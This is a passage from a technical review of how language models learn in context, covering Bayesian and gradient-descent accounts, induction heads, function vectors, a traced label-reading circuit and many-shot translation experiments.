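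Long continuations are also a harsh test, because a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each flip will do so at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of those of 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by concentrating on short continuations and discarding outliers, but some models still failed. These results suggest that Bayes' rule can be a good approximation for some models over short continuations, but a poor guide to how certain a model should be.

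### Adding up evidence for a persona

An approximate theory can still predict behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how many demonstrations a model needs to adopt a different persona, meaning a consistent set of attitudes in its answers. They combined demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's residual stream. To find the vector, they took one layer's average activity on prompts that fit the persona and subtracted its average on prompts that do not.

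Their formula gives the logarithm of the odds on the persona c over its absence c′:

ln [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

The constant b represents the prior, N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the strength of the steering vector. γ and a set the size of the effects of the demonstrations and the steering vector, respectively. If α is 0, every demonstration adds the same amount, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. The film-review example then has b = ln(1/99), about −4.6, and γ = ln 4, about 1.4, and the odds pass 1 to 1 at the fourth agreeing demonstration. If α is above 0, later demonstrations add less. With α = 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the odds reach 1 to 1 only at about the eleventh.

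The experiments used up to 128 demonstrations. Each contained a question about whether the model would say a given statement, followed by the persona's yes or no answer. The five personas were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and a belief that life has no meaning. The fitting answer was yes for half of the statements, so a model could not succeed by always answering yes. Bigelow and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but also tested Qwen and Gemma models with 7 and 9 billion weights.

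The probability of a persona-matching answer followed an S-shaped curve. The first demonstrations changed little, a rapid shift followed, and the curve then flattened. Steering towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so that fewer demonstrations were enough, and steering away moved it to the right. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes the more likely outcome:

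N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Predicted and measured values of N* had a correlation of 0.97. Predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Results were similar for a task that permuted the labels positive, neutral and negative.

These correlations show that the formula is useful for prediction, but they don't establish that the network performs Bayesian inference. The formula has four adjustable parameters and describes averages over many prompts, and work by Arora and colleagues suggests that other S-shaped curves might do as well. Bigelow and colleagues also departed from the simplest Bayesian model by adding the discount α, because earlier work had found that evidence builds up less than proportionally with the number of demonstrations. A more specific success is that the effects of demonstrations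 and steering add in log-odds, when they could easily have interacted in a more complicated way. However, very strong steering breaks this pattern, and steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula also covers only a choice between two possibilities.

### One step of gradient descent as attention

The second theory concerns the procedure a network might use. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves the weights a short step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simplified attention head can produce the same prediction a model would make after one such step, without changing its own weights.

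Take a model with a single weight w that predicts y = wx, and let the error be half the sum of squared differences over the demonstrations:

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this error with respect to w is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the slope is −Σ xᵢyᵢ. One step of size η goes against the slope, which gives a new weight of η Σ xᵢyᵢ. For a new input q, the prediction is therefore

ŷ = (η Σ xᵢyᵢ) q = Σ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢq)

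An attention head computes something very similar. It forms a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each earlier position. The match between the query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value the head copies. In linear attention, the match is the product of the query and the key, so the output is the sum of value × key × query over the earlier positions. If the key is xᵢ, the value is ηyᵢ and the query is q, this sum equals the prediction above.

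With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), Σ xᵢyᵢ is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. A step size of 0.2 changes the weight from 0 to 2, so the prediction for the input 3 is 6. The attention head also produces 6, without calculating a weight, by adding 0.2 × 2 × (1 × 3) = 1.2 from the first demonstration and 0.2 × 4 × (2 × 3) = 4.8 from the second. Von Oswald and colleagues use the average error instead of the sum, so the equivalent step size in their version is 0.4.

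Unlike linear attention heads, those of ordinary language models apply softmax, a function that turns the matches into positive fractions that add up to 1, so each head outputs a weighted average of the values. With keys of 1 and 2, a query of 3 and the labels 2 and 4 as values, softmax attention gives about 3.9. An average of 2 and 4 can't reach the correct answer, 6, unless another part of the network rescales it. The exact equivalence therefore holds for linear attention, but a full transformer needs additional components to do the same.

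### What networks learn when trained on regression

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of regression problems, each with a newly drawn rule and, in most experiments, ten demonstrations. The trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made nearly identical predictions. Weights partway between the trained ones and those from the proof also gave the same error, which suggests that training had found essentially the same solution. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the curvature of the error.

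The need for this correction appears once inputs have two dimensions. Suppose one demonstration has input (1, 0) and label 1, and another has input (0, 3) and label 3. Weights of (1, 1) fit both perfectly. One step of gradient descent from zero gives weights of η × (1, 9), and no value of η makes both equal to 1. With η = 1, the first weight is correct but the second is nine times too large.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used this kind of difference to find out which procedure a trained transformer resembles. They proved that transformers can carry out a step of gradient descent or of an exact method for regression. Then they trained a 16-layer transformer on problems with eight inputs and compared its predictions with those of several textbook methods. On data without noise, its predictions closely matched those of ordinary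 least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights exactly. They matched much less closely those of a single step of gradient descent, or of a method that averages the labels of the most similar examples.

The learning algorithm that best matched the network changed with the network's depth and the amount of noise, and the largest networks behaved like Bayesian estimators. In preliminary tests, the researchers could also recover the weights of the regression rule from activity in the later layers. This suggests that the network computes something like a small model of the demonstrations rather than merely imitating the answers.

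These results are good evidence that a transformer can learn a learning procedure, but they don't show which one. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account, rather than gradient descent. The one-weight example is consistent with both, because a second-order method would divide Σ xᵢyᵢ = 10 by the curvature Σ xᵢ² = 5 and also get a weight of 2. The step size of 0.2 works so well because it is 1 divided by that curvature.

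The more serious limitation is that these experiments used small networks trained specifically to predict the answers in lists of regression examples. Von Oswald and colleagues also placed each input and its label together in a single token. Language models train on ordinary text, where a demonstration usually spans many tokens and few documents are lists of input-output pairs. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) examines whether the result carries over to such models. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Their experiments establish a possible mechanism but do not show that GPT-3 used it on film reviews.

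### Describing the prompt as a change in weights

A later account avoids the restriction to regression. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin and colleagues describe the effect of a prompt as an implicit update to the weights of the feed-forward layer that follows attention. The basic algebra is short. Let a be the vector that enters a weight matrix W when the prompt contains only the question, and let a + δ be the vector when the prompt also contains demonstrations. The attention heads are responsible for the difference δ. Now define

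ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The original weights with demonstrations thus give the same result as altered weights without them. With single numbers, if W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 1, the demonstrations change the output from 6 to 9. Raising the weight from 3 to 4.5 would do the same to the original input of 2.

This identity holds without linear attention or special training, so it applies to pretrained language models too. Matching a whole transformer block exactly requires a further correction, because the residual stream also carries δ past the feed-forward layer.

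The identity holds for any δ, including one caused by irrelevant text. It shows that a temporary change in a layer's input can have the same effect as a change in its weights, but not that this change reduces error on the demonstrations. The equivalent update also depends on a, and therefore on the question, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later questions. Calling the process learning would still require showing that the implicit updates improve as demonstrations are added.

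### Where the theories agree and where they differ

The Bayesian formula specifies which prediction a model should make, given a prior and some evidence, but not how the network computes it. Gradient descent is one way to compute a prediction, and it may be a way to carry out the Bayesian calculation. On this point, Akyürek and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

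In regression, the two theories can lead to the same prediction. Suppose the labels contain random noise and the prior for the weight is a bell curve centred on zero. The average Bayesian estimate of the weight is then the solution of ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights. For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), this solution is 10 / (5 + λ), where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. With λ = 5, the weight is 1. One step of gradient descent from zero with step size 0.1 also gives 1. Both methods therefore predict 3 for the input 3, and that prediction alone cannot show whether the network applied a prior or took a gradient step.

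The theories do make different predictions when stated precisely. A learner that can only choose from a fixed list of tasks will never learn a task missing from the list, because under Bayes' rule a task with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the examples show. A regression procedure can fit a new rule from the same family. GPT-3's success at mapping sports to animals is therefore evidence against a short fixed list, although it is compatible with a prior that covers many combinations.

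Results with random labels favour the Bayesian explanation. If a learner starts with a weight of zero and the labels are random signs, the terms of Σ xᵢyᵢ cancel on average, so the learner gains no systematic preference. A model that has recognised the task can still answer correctly. Supporters of the gradient-descent theory could reply that a language model starts from what it already knows, not from zero. This is reasonable, but then the earlier knowledge explains most of the model's success and gradient descent explains little.

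In the simplest version of each theory, the order of demonstrations doesn't matter, because the sum Σ xᵢyᵢ and the product of likelihoods in the film-review example are the same in any order. Models that give more weight to recent demonstrations therefore do neither calculation exactly. But order can matter in gradient descent that processes one demonstration at a time, and in a Bayesian model of connected text, so a preference for recent examples doesn't show which broader theory is correct.

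### How the variety of training tasks changes the strategy

The same kind of network can also recognise stored tasks or apply a general procedure, depending on its training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this with Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of chains, K, and also tested them on chains outside the training set.

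A network can predict the next state in two main ways. It can work out which training chain produced the sequence and use the transition probabilities stored for that chain. This resembles Xie and colleagues' theory and needs only a short sequence, but it fails on new chains. Alternatively, the network can count how often each state has followed the current one in the sequence. If the current state has occurred eight times before and state 7 followed it six times, the network can give state 7 a probability of 75%. Counting works for any chain but needs more data. Each approach also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, not which state follows which, making four strategies in all.

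Early in training, the networks relied on crude counting. When K was below a first threshold, they then memorised the training chains. Above it, they switched abruptly to counting transitions and could predict new chains. When K was between this threshold and a second, higher one, they lost this ability with further training as they began to memorise the training chains. Above the second threshold, they kept counting transitions indefinitely.

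Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between circuits that develop at different speeds, and the second to a limit on how many chains the network can reliably store and retrieve. They identified the circuits by removing the information carried by one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. A single network could therefore switch strategies during training, although these results do not show it using all four at once.

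In this setting, recognising a task and learning one are both forms of Bayesian inference, but with different priors. The prior for the memorising strategies covers only the K training chains, while the prior for the generalising ones covers the broad family those chains come from. Bigelow and colleagues report that Wurgaft and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), likewise found in toy settings that a Bayesian framework can unify different observations about in-context learning.

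The thresholds apply to small networks trained on chains that the researchers could count, and ordinary text has no comparable list of tasks. Gibson and colleagues also found that, under some designs of a simplified model, the kind of circuit that memorises chains can generalise to new ones. Two networks could therefore predict unfamiliar chains equally well with different circuits, and an experimenter would have to look inside them to tell them apart.

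## What happens inside the network?

In the film review prompt, the model produces its answer from the residual stream at the final "Output:". Only attention heads can bring information there from the demonstrations, so researchers can start by finding out which heads do this and what information they carry.

Researchers mostly use two kinds of test. In an ablation, they remove an attention head's contribution, by setting its output to zero or replacing it with its average, and measure how much worse the model does. In patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some of the activity from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to match the first's, the copied activity carried information the answer depends on.

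### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

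The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "cat", its query matches positions that record a preceding "cat", and it copies "sat" from there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the first head has copied this information forward.

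On the film-review prompt, a head that only repeats literal sequences would match the final "Output:" to the four earlier ones, which are followed by "foo", "bar", "foo" and "bar". It would make both labels more likely than other words without favouring the right one. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads can also match text that is similar but not identical. Such a head could copy "bar" because the last review resembles the other favourable ones.

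Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed attention heads. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The researchers called their evidence strong and causal for small networks made only of attention layers, but correlational for large models.

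*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ablation in larger networks. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion became much worse. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. But continuing a token sequence is what defines an induction head, so the result doesn't show that these heads also carry out tasks such as translation.

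### Function vectors

A prompt can demonstrate a task whose answer is nowhere in the prompt. If it pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and ends with "early", no attention head can copy "late" from it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where the network represents the task itself. They found a few attention heads whose combined output, which they call a function vector, makes a model perform the task even on a prompt without demonstrations.

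To find the heads, they first ran the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task and recorded each head's average output at the last position. Then they shuffled the outputs among the demonstrations, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the effect:

effect of the head = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

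If the shuffled prompt gives "late" a probability of 0.10 and replacing one head's output raises this to 0.16, the head's effect is 0.06. A head's score is its average effect over tasks and prompts. Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers add this vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers.

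The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating into French, and forming past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | The same, with function vector | No demonstrations | The same, with function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
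| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so the figures show how much of that performance the vector restores. Even without the vector, shuffled demonstrations restore a third to a half of it, presumably because they still show what inputs and outputs look like. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "The word X means", it produced the antonym of X 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

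A function vector does not contain the answer. The same antonym vector is used for every word, so later layers have to work out the particular antonym. This would explain why adding the vector late in the network has much less effect. A function vector often encodes which words are likely outputs, but Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a fully working vector from that information alone.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar at about the same time. They used the whole residual stream at the last position instead of selected heads. In the procedure, as *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes it, the experimenter patches this vector into a prompt that contains only a new input, tries each layer, and keeps the layer that gives the best accuracy. Pythia 12B correctly gave the last item of a list 9% of the time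 with no demonstrations, 98% with the task vector, and 100% with ordinary demonstrations. The task vector worked less well for naming the previous letter of the alphabet, where it reached 24%, compared with 42% for demonstrations.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) concludes that the two methods extract similar representations. But the paper's attempts to use function vectors without demonstrations failed in Google's Gemma 3 models, so the technique as it stands does not work in every model family.

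### Which heads carry few-shot accuracy?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much the head attended to the token that an induction head should copy. For the function-vector score, they applied Todd and colleagues' measure to ten-shot prompts. They classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads.

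Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. In seven models no head belonged to both types, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. However, the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads. Removing induction heads can therefore damage the function-vector mechanism by accident. Yin and Steinhardt guarded against this by excluding the top heads of the other type from each ablation.

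With these exclusions, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights lowered few-shot accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. The two types had similar effects only in the smallest model.

Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they measured what they call token-loss difference, the comparison of loss at the 50th and 500th tokens that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from measuring two different abilities. Long documents repeat names and phrases, which an induction head can copy, whereas few-shot tasks often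 require an answer that is not in the prompt.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for helping the model on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. They used separate tasks for scoring and evaluation, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) found that removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer harmed few-shot performance more than removing random heads, in models with up to a billion weights. Some of those induction heads may also have carried function vectors. Sabry and Belz also strengthened induction heads by adding copied token sequences to the training text, but this did not reliably improve few-shot performance.

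Training records from the Pythia models suggest how the two types are related. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

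They prefer the explanation that training first builds the simpler mechanism and then replaces it in some heads with a more effective one. Alternatively, these heads might perform both functions, and their induction scores might fall only because their attention becomes more varied. This second explanation would make it harder to explain why function-vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a more direct test.

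### A circuit for the foo and bar prompt

A function vector represents a task in general, but a labelling prompt also requires the model to choose between two particular words. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) make this choice. Their prompts put an arrow between each sentence and its label, so the first film review becomes "a pale imitation -> foo". The prompt ends with an arrow after the new review.

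According to Gao and Gao, the model uses the label positions as memory. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy each sentence's class into the position of its label, so the residual stream at the first "foo" holds both the label and the fact that the sentence before it was unfavourable. At the final arrow, other heads record that the new review is favourable. About ninety reader heads in the upper layers then compare this class with the classes stored at the labels, attend most to the labels of favourable reviews, and copy "bar" to the final position. Later layers convert much of what these heads collect into a higher score for "bar".

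In attention terms, the class is the key and the label is the value. A reader resembles an induction head, but it matches on the class of the preceding sentence rather than on the preceding token.

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found a gate that lets the model read labels from the prompt once a label has occurred at least twice. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per label, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six.

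Because softmax attention always adds up to 1, a reader with nothing to copy must still attend to something. It puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call the attention sink. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect repeated labels, and others collect this signal at the final arrow. There it changes the readers' queries so that the sink gets a lower score. For one reader, the share of attention on the matching labels is

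m = nₘeᴸ / [nₘeᴸ + (N − nₘ) + c + eˢ]

N is the number of labels in the prompt, and nₘ is the number whose class matches the new sentence. L is the score of a matching label and S is the score of the sink, both measured relative to a label that does not match. c stands for everything else in the prompt.

The film-review prompt has four labels, and the two "bar" labels match. If L is 2, S is 4 and c is negligible, the reader puts 21% of its attention on those two. In one of the readers that Gao and Gao measured, the gate signal lowered the sink's score by 3.25 nats relative to the matching labels. The same drop here would reduce S to 0.75 and raise the share to 78%.

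After fitting the constants for each head, Gao and Gao found that the formula was accurate to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B on prompts with 12 demonstrations, but overestimated the attention on prompts with 18. Each head gave the matching labels a nearly fixed total amount of attention, so adding demonstrations spread that total over more labels.

The readers also favour late demonstrations. About two dozen brake heads counter this by lowering the score of the most recent label. Removing them increased the correct label's lead in Qwen3-4B by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. Even in the intact model, the two effects do not cancel exactly. Reordering the demonstrations did not change the average lead, but it shifted the lead by more than a nat on half of the prompts. This imbalance may explain the order effects that Kossen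 and colleagues observed in other models.

### Testing each connection

Gao and Gao tested these steps by patching between pairs of prompts that match token for token except for one change. In one pair, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout, which reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, they copied only the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 from the swapped prompt into the original, and this transferred 86% of the effect. The values therefore carry most of the information about the label's identity.

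In another pair, they kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class. The correct label's lead fell by 2.87 nats, and activity at the label positions in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. In the eight readers with the sharpest attention, this effect came through the keys and not the values. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the lead by only 0.08 nats, so the later layers use the sentence's class rather than its wording.

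Patching tests can show what a model has learned only if they are selective. Copying the keys and values at the label positions in every layer exactly reproduced the effect of swapping the labels, but Gao and Gao prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the original and swapped prompts differ only at those positions.

To measure how much of the effect passes through the reader heads, they again flipped the class of one demonstration, but copied only the outputs of twenty reader heads at the final arrow. With the invented labels "zorp" and "quil", the flip lowered the lead by 1.80 nats, and copying these outputs transferred 1.08 nats of that drop. With "foo" and "bar", it transferred 0.54 of 0.95 nats. So about 60% of the effect of a class flip passes through these twenty heads.

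No single reader is essential. Removing the most important one lowered the lead by 0.09 nats, whereas removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao attribute the large number of readers to the limited output of each head, since none contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. But the heads are not simply interchangeable, because amplifying three of the twenty readers did not make up for removing the other seventeen.

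They also tested whether the identified heads are sufficient. At the final arrow of Qwen3-4B, they kept 189 of the model's 1,152 heads and replaced the outputs of the others with reference values. The correct label then had a larger lead than in the intact model. This is good evidence that the selected heads can produce the behaviour, but they do not reproduce the model exactly, because the excluded heads normally reduce that lead. The test left all earlier positions unchanged, so it does not cover the writer heads.

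### Demonstrations against word meanings

Gao and Gao next replaced the invented labels with words that describe the classes, such as "animal" and "food" for sentences about animals and food. They tested each prompt twice, once with the labels matching their classes and once with the labels swapped. Both times, they measured how far the label that fit the pattern in the demonstrations led the other label.

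In Qwen3-4B, the demonstrated label led the other by an average of 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with exchanged ones, which corresponds to being about 220 times and 1.4 times as likely. Half the sum of the two leads, about 2.9 nats, is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference, about 2.5, is the part that follows the meanings of the words. Across the three models, the first part ranged from 2.7 to 2.9 nats and the second from 2.2 to 2.7.

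This calculation from two measurements would give two numbers whatever the model did internally. Ablation gives better evidence for separate mechanisms. Removing the feed-forward layers outside the circuit worsened performance by 3.8 nats with natural labels but by 1.1 with invented ones. This suggests that much of the influence of word meaning on the answer passes through parts of the model outside the circuit.

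Both parts grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, but the part that follows the demonstrations grew faster. The model with 0.6 billion weights already had readers, brakes and a gate, so the tendency of larger models to follow flipped labels may come from a change in the balance between existing parts. In the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B, both parts were about 2.5 times larger than in the base model, and their ratio was almost unchanged.

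### How far the account extends

Gao and Gao's paper is a preprint and covers only short sentences, mostly sorted into two classes, with at most 12 demonstrations in the main experiments. Most tests used models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and none used a model with more than 8 billion. Within that range, all three model families shared the same general design but differed in some connections.

| Finding | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
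|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a class flip carried by twenty readers (zorp/quil; foo/bar) | 60%; 57% | 105%; 117% | 45%; 54% |
| Adding the gate signal opens the read | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing the repeat detectors changes the gate signal | yes | yes | yes |
| Removing the repeat detectors changes the answer as predicted | yes | no | no |
| Late layers relay part of the readers' output | yes | yes | no |
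| Two heads do much of the work of recording the new sentence's class | yes | no | no |

A share above 100% means other parts of the network partly cancel the readers' effect. Llama's gate was also much weaker. When no label was repeated, Llama still produced a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Even in Qwen3-4B, removing the repeat detectors eliminated only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels. Gao and Gao do not know where the rest comes from.

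To investigate why a gate exists, the researchers trained transformers with 3.4 million weights from scratch on a similar task. No gate formed when copying a label was always correct. When the correct answer could be predicted only if a label had been repeated, four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The pretrained models may have developed a gate for a similar reason, since copying from unrelated text is often a mistake.

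The circuit can only match classes that the model already represents. Gao and Gao found that their models never learned to label words by their third letter or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Writing the missing class signal into the network by hand raised accuracy on such prompts from 50% to 71%. They found no step that resembled gradient descent. In this setting, the demonstrations attach new names to a distinction the model can already make. Larger models may do more, since the largest Codex model learned something about a hidden formula for labelling lists of numbers. This circuit does not explain how it did so.

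### Are readers and function-vector heads the same thing?

Work on a simpler type of pattern connects the two descriptions. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two sequences of arbitrary words that followed one rule and asked it to complete a third. For the rule ABA, the prompt might contain "lamp river lamp" and "coat seven coat", followed by "paper green", which the model should complete with "paper". The model got 95% of these problems right.

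Yang and colleagues found that the network completes the pattern in three stages. Heads in the early layers mark each word's role in its sequence, A or B, according to which words are the same. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the word with that role in the unfinished sequence. To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts in which the same word played different roles. They also removed the heads of each type in order of importance, and the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero.

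Scores for symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.82 with function-vector scores, but only at 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same set. Some of the high correlation may come from the method, because both scores measure how much a head changes the answer to the same ABA and ABB problems, while ordinary induction scores measure attention on random tokens. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the 2022 suggestion that the heads that copy literal sequences also perform more abstract matching.

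Gao and Gao's circuit has a similar layout. In both accounts, earlier heads write an abstract property at the last item of each demonstration, and later heads at the end of the prompt read and use it. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations. The similarity to ordinary induction heads is again weak. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores kept the reader heads from copying, and removing them increased the correct label's lead by about a nat. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that literal copying contributes little to few-shot accuracy.

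But readers and function vectors carry different information. Todd and colleagues average each head's output over many prompts, which removes whatever depends on the particular question. If the correct label is "foo" for half the reviews and "bar" for the other half, the readers' average output favours neither. It could lead later layers to produce one of the two labels, but it couldn't determine which. Gao and Gao compare function vectors to the signal that records the new sentence's class, and that signal also differs from question to question.

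The descriptions therefore overlap more than they conflict. A single head's output could have a constant part that identifies the task and a variable part that helps select the answer. Todd and colleagues' method would detect the constant part, while Gao and Gao's class flip would mainly detect the variable part. Measuring both parts in the same heads, on the same labelling prompts, would show how often one head serves both functions.

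## How can one tell an uncovered ability from a newly taught one?

A higher score with demonstrations could mean that they brought out a latent ability or that they taught the model something new. Researchers can look for evidence of which happened without tracing attention heads. They can measure how quickly the score rises as they add demonstrations, work out whether the demonstrations contain enough information to specify the skill, or remove the demonstrations and sample many answers to the same question. Each test gives useful evidence, but none is conclusive.

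### How quickly the score rises

As examples are added to the prompt, the model's score should level off early if it only recognises a familiar task and keep rising if it learns a new one. Pan and colleagues found both patterns. Scores stayed flat when the examples had random labels and rose when they had abstract ones.

The gains from adding examples vary more widely in translation. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (Lu, Jhajj and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ten languages that appear little in training text, with up to 1,000 sentence pairs in the prompt. Its main measure, chrF++, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing short sequences of characters and words with those in a reference translation. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated from English into Mauritian Creole, going from 5 to 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised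 its score only from 58.3 to 60.8. For Oro, a Nigerian language, the score rose from 23.3 to 42.9. Gemini had probably already learned Mauritian Creole fairly well in training and had much more to learn about Oro.

A model's score can jump with the first demonstration and then climb gradually as more are added. On spBLEU, another measure of overlap, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.8 on Tamazight with no demonstrations, 9.0 with one and 17.0 with 250. Tamazight uses the Tifinagh alphabet, so the first demonstration may simply have shown Gemma which script to use, while later ones supplied vocabulary.

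But how quickly a model picks up a task does not reliably show whether the demonstrations uncovered an ability or taught a new one. Under the Bayesian theory, a model may need several demonstrations to recognise a task it already knows if that task has a low prior probability, while one demonstration is enough to teach it the translation of a new word.

A flat curve can also mean that the model handles long prompts badly. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested two models of about 8 billion weights on Javanese and Sundanese, with up to about a million tokens of examples. The gains levelled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. Scores fell near the limit of the context window, in some cases below the zero-shot score. The longer prompts contained more vocabulary, so the models still had more to learn.

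### Hundreds or thousands of demonstrations

Much of the interest in long prompts comes from *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal and colleagues. According to Salim and colleagues, it found strong gains from hundreds of demonstrations on many tasks, including translation into low-resource languages, and performance on some tasks approached or matched that of specialised systems. However, the longest prompt did not always perform best.

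Large gains of this kind may not require the model to learn a rule. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested a long-context version of Llama-2-7B on five classification datasets with between 6 and 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. With 151 labels, though, ten demonstrations leave at least 141 without an example. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model mainly finds the demonstrations most similar to the new input and uses their labels. A longer prompt would then help because it is more likely to contain a close match.

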